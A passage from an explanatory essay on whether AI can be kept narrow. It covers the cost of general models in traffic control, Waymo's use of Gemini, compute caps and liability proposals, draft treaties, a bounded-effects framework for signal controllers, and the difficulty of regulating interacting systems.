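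Specialists also have an advantage when a job requires many fast, repetitive decisions that must each cost little. A controller that makes two hundred decisions a second makes about 17 million a day. If a general model cost a tenth of a cent per decision, the city would pay about $17,000 a day for work a small program can do almost for free. The city could still use a general model to design that program, and the system on the street would remain narrow. This is close to Drexler's separation between developing a service and providing it.

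Self-driving systems are moving towards a mix of narrow and general AI. In December 2025, Waymo described a design in which one component combines sensor data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, helps with unusual scenes. Waymo trained the vision-language model with Gemini, Google's general model, to make use of Gemini's knowledge of the world. Waymo then uses large models to train smaller ones that run in the car. A leading narrow-task system now draws on a general one because rare situations, such as closed freeway lanes, require knowledge of more than roads. Even with that knowledge, Waymo's cars still drove into closed lanes in 2026.

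A robotaxi of this kind can still only control the car. But its makers can no longer rely on its ignorance of people to keep it safe, and a driving system built from a general model may inherit more from that model than they intended. Engineers would have to test for this rather than assume it hasn't happened, as they could before.

### Keeping AI narrow by rule

Since the market may not keep AI narrow, some researchers want governments to do it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes capping computing power at 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations a second to run it. He would also make developers strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and treat weaker, narrower or more passive ones more leniently. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and worked on the pruning experiments, also favours tool AI. He wants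 companies to have to meet safety standards before they sell a system, as drug makers do.

Inspectors can count chips and estimate computing power much more easily than they can measure generality, but computing power is only a proxy for generality. A cap on computing power could block a very large protein model and permit a smaller model that can do many different tasks. The cap also weakens as methods improve. If developers needed a third as much computing power each year for the same result, then after four years they could stay under the cap while building a system that would once have required 81 times the limit.

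Other proposals target the most capable systems, regardless of how narrow they are. A statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The following month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor of the institute Karnofsky reviewed, published a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Neither proposal would affect today's signal controllers or require new systems to do only one job.

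Mateusz comes closer to defining narrowness itself. A developer would state how large a system's effects could be, and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain. For a signal controller, the statement might look like this:

| | Limit on effects | How people can interrupt them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | Hardware enforces minimum crossing times and blocks conflicting greens | Engineers can return to the old timer within a minute |
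| Outside the domain | No connection except to the lights | Nobody can give a patient back the half-hour an ambulance lost |

The developer would also list abilities the system must not have. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs should not be good at modelling human psychology or copying itself to other computers. A regulator could test for these abilities, which seems more useful than asking whether a system is "narrow".

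The last cell of the table is the difficult one. Mateusz wants effects inside the domain to be unable to spread outside it, but roads exist to connect other parts of people's lives. Mateusz counts self-driving cars as a high-risk domain because the abilities that make them useful are hard to separate from those that can do serious damage. The approach also requires people to understand the domain well, which rules out uses such as automating AI safety research as a whole.

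Opponents doubt that such rules would hold. Ngo argues that we should not rely on global coordination to stop people from building unbounded agents, because people are generally bad at coordinating globally. Mateusz writes that the largest AI companies are not interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded, since they see general AI as the best way to get the benefits. Mateusz hopes that a bounded design with nearly the same short-term profits could interest them. If Gwern's argument is right, even slightly lower profits may be too great a disadvantage in a competitive market, although a rule that binds every competitor would remove much of that disadvantage.

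Even an enforceable rule must define the system it applies to. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, AI agents that work towards a shared high-risk purpose would be assessed as one system. But the controller, the navigation app and the robotaxi fleet in a city share no purpose and belong to different owners. Each could pass its own inspection without anyone having to examine their combined effect on road B.
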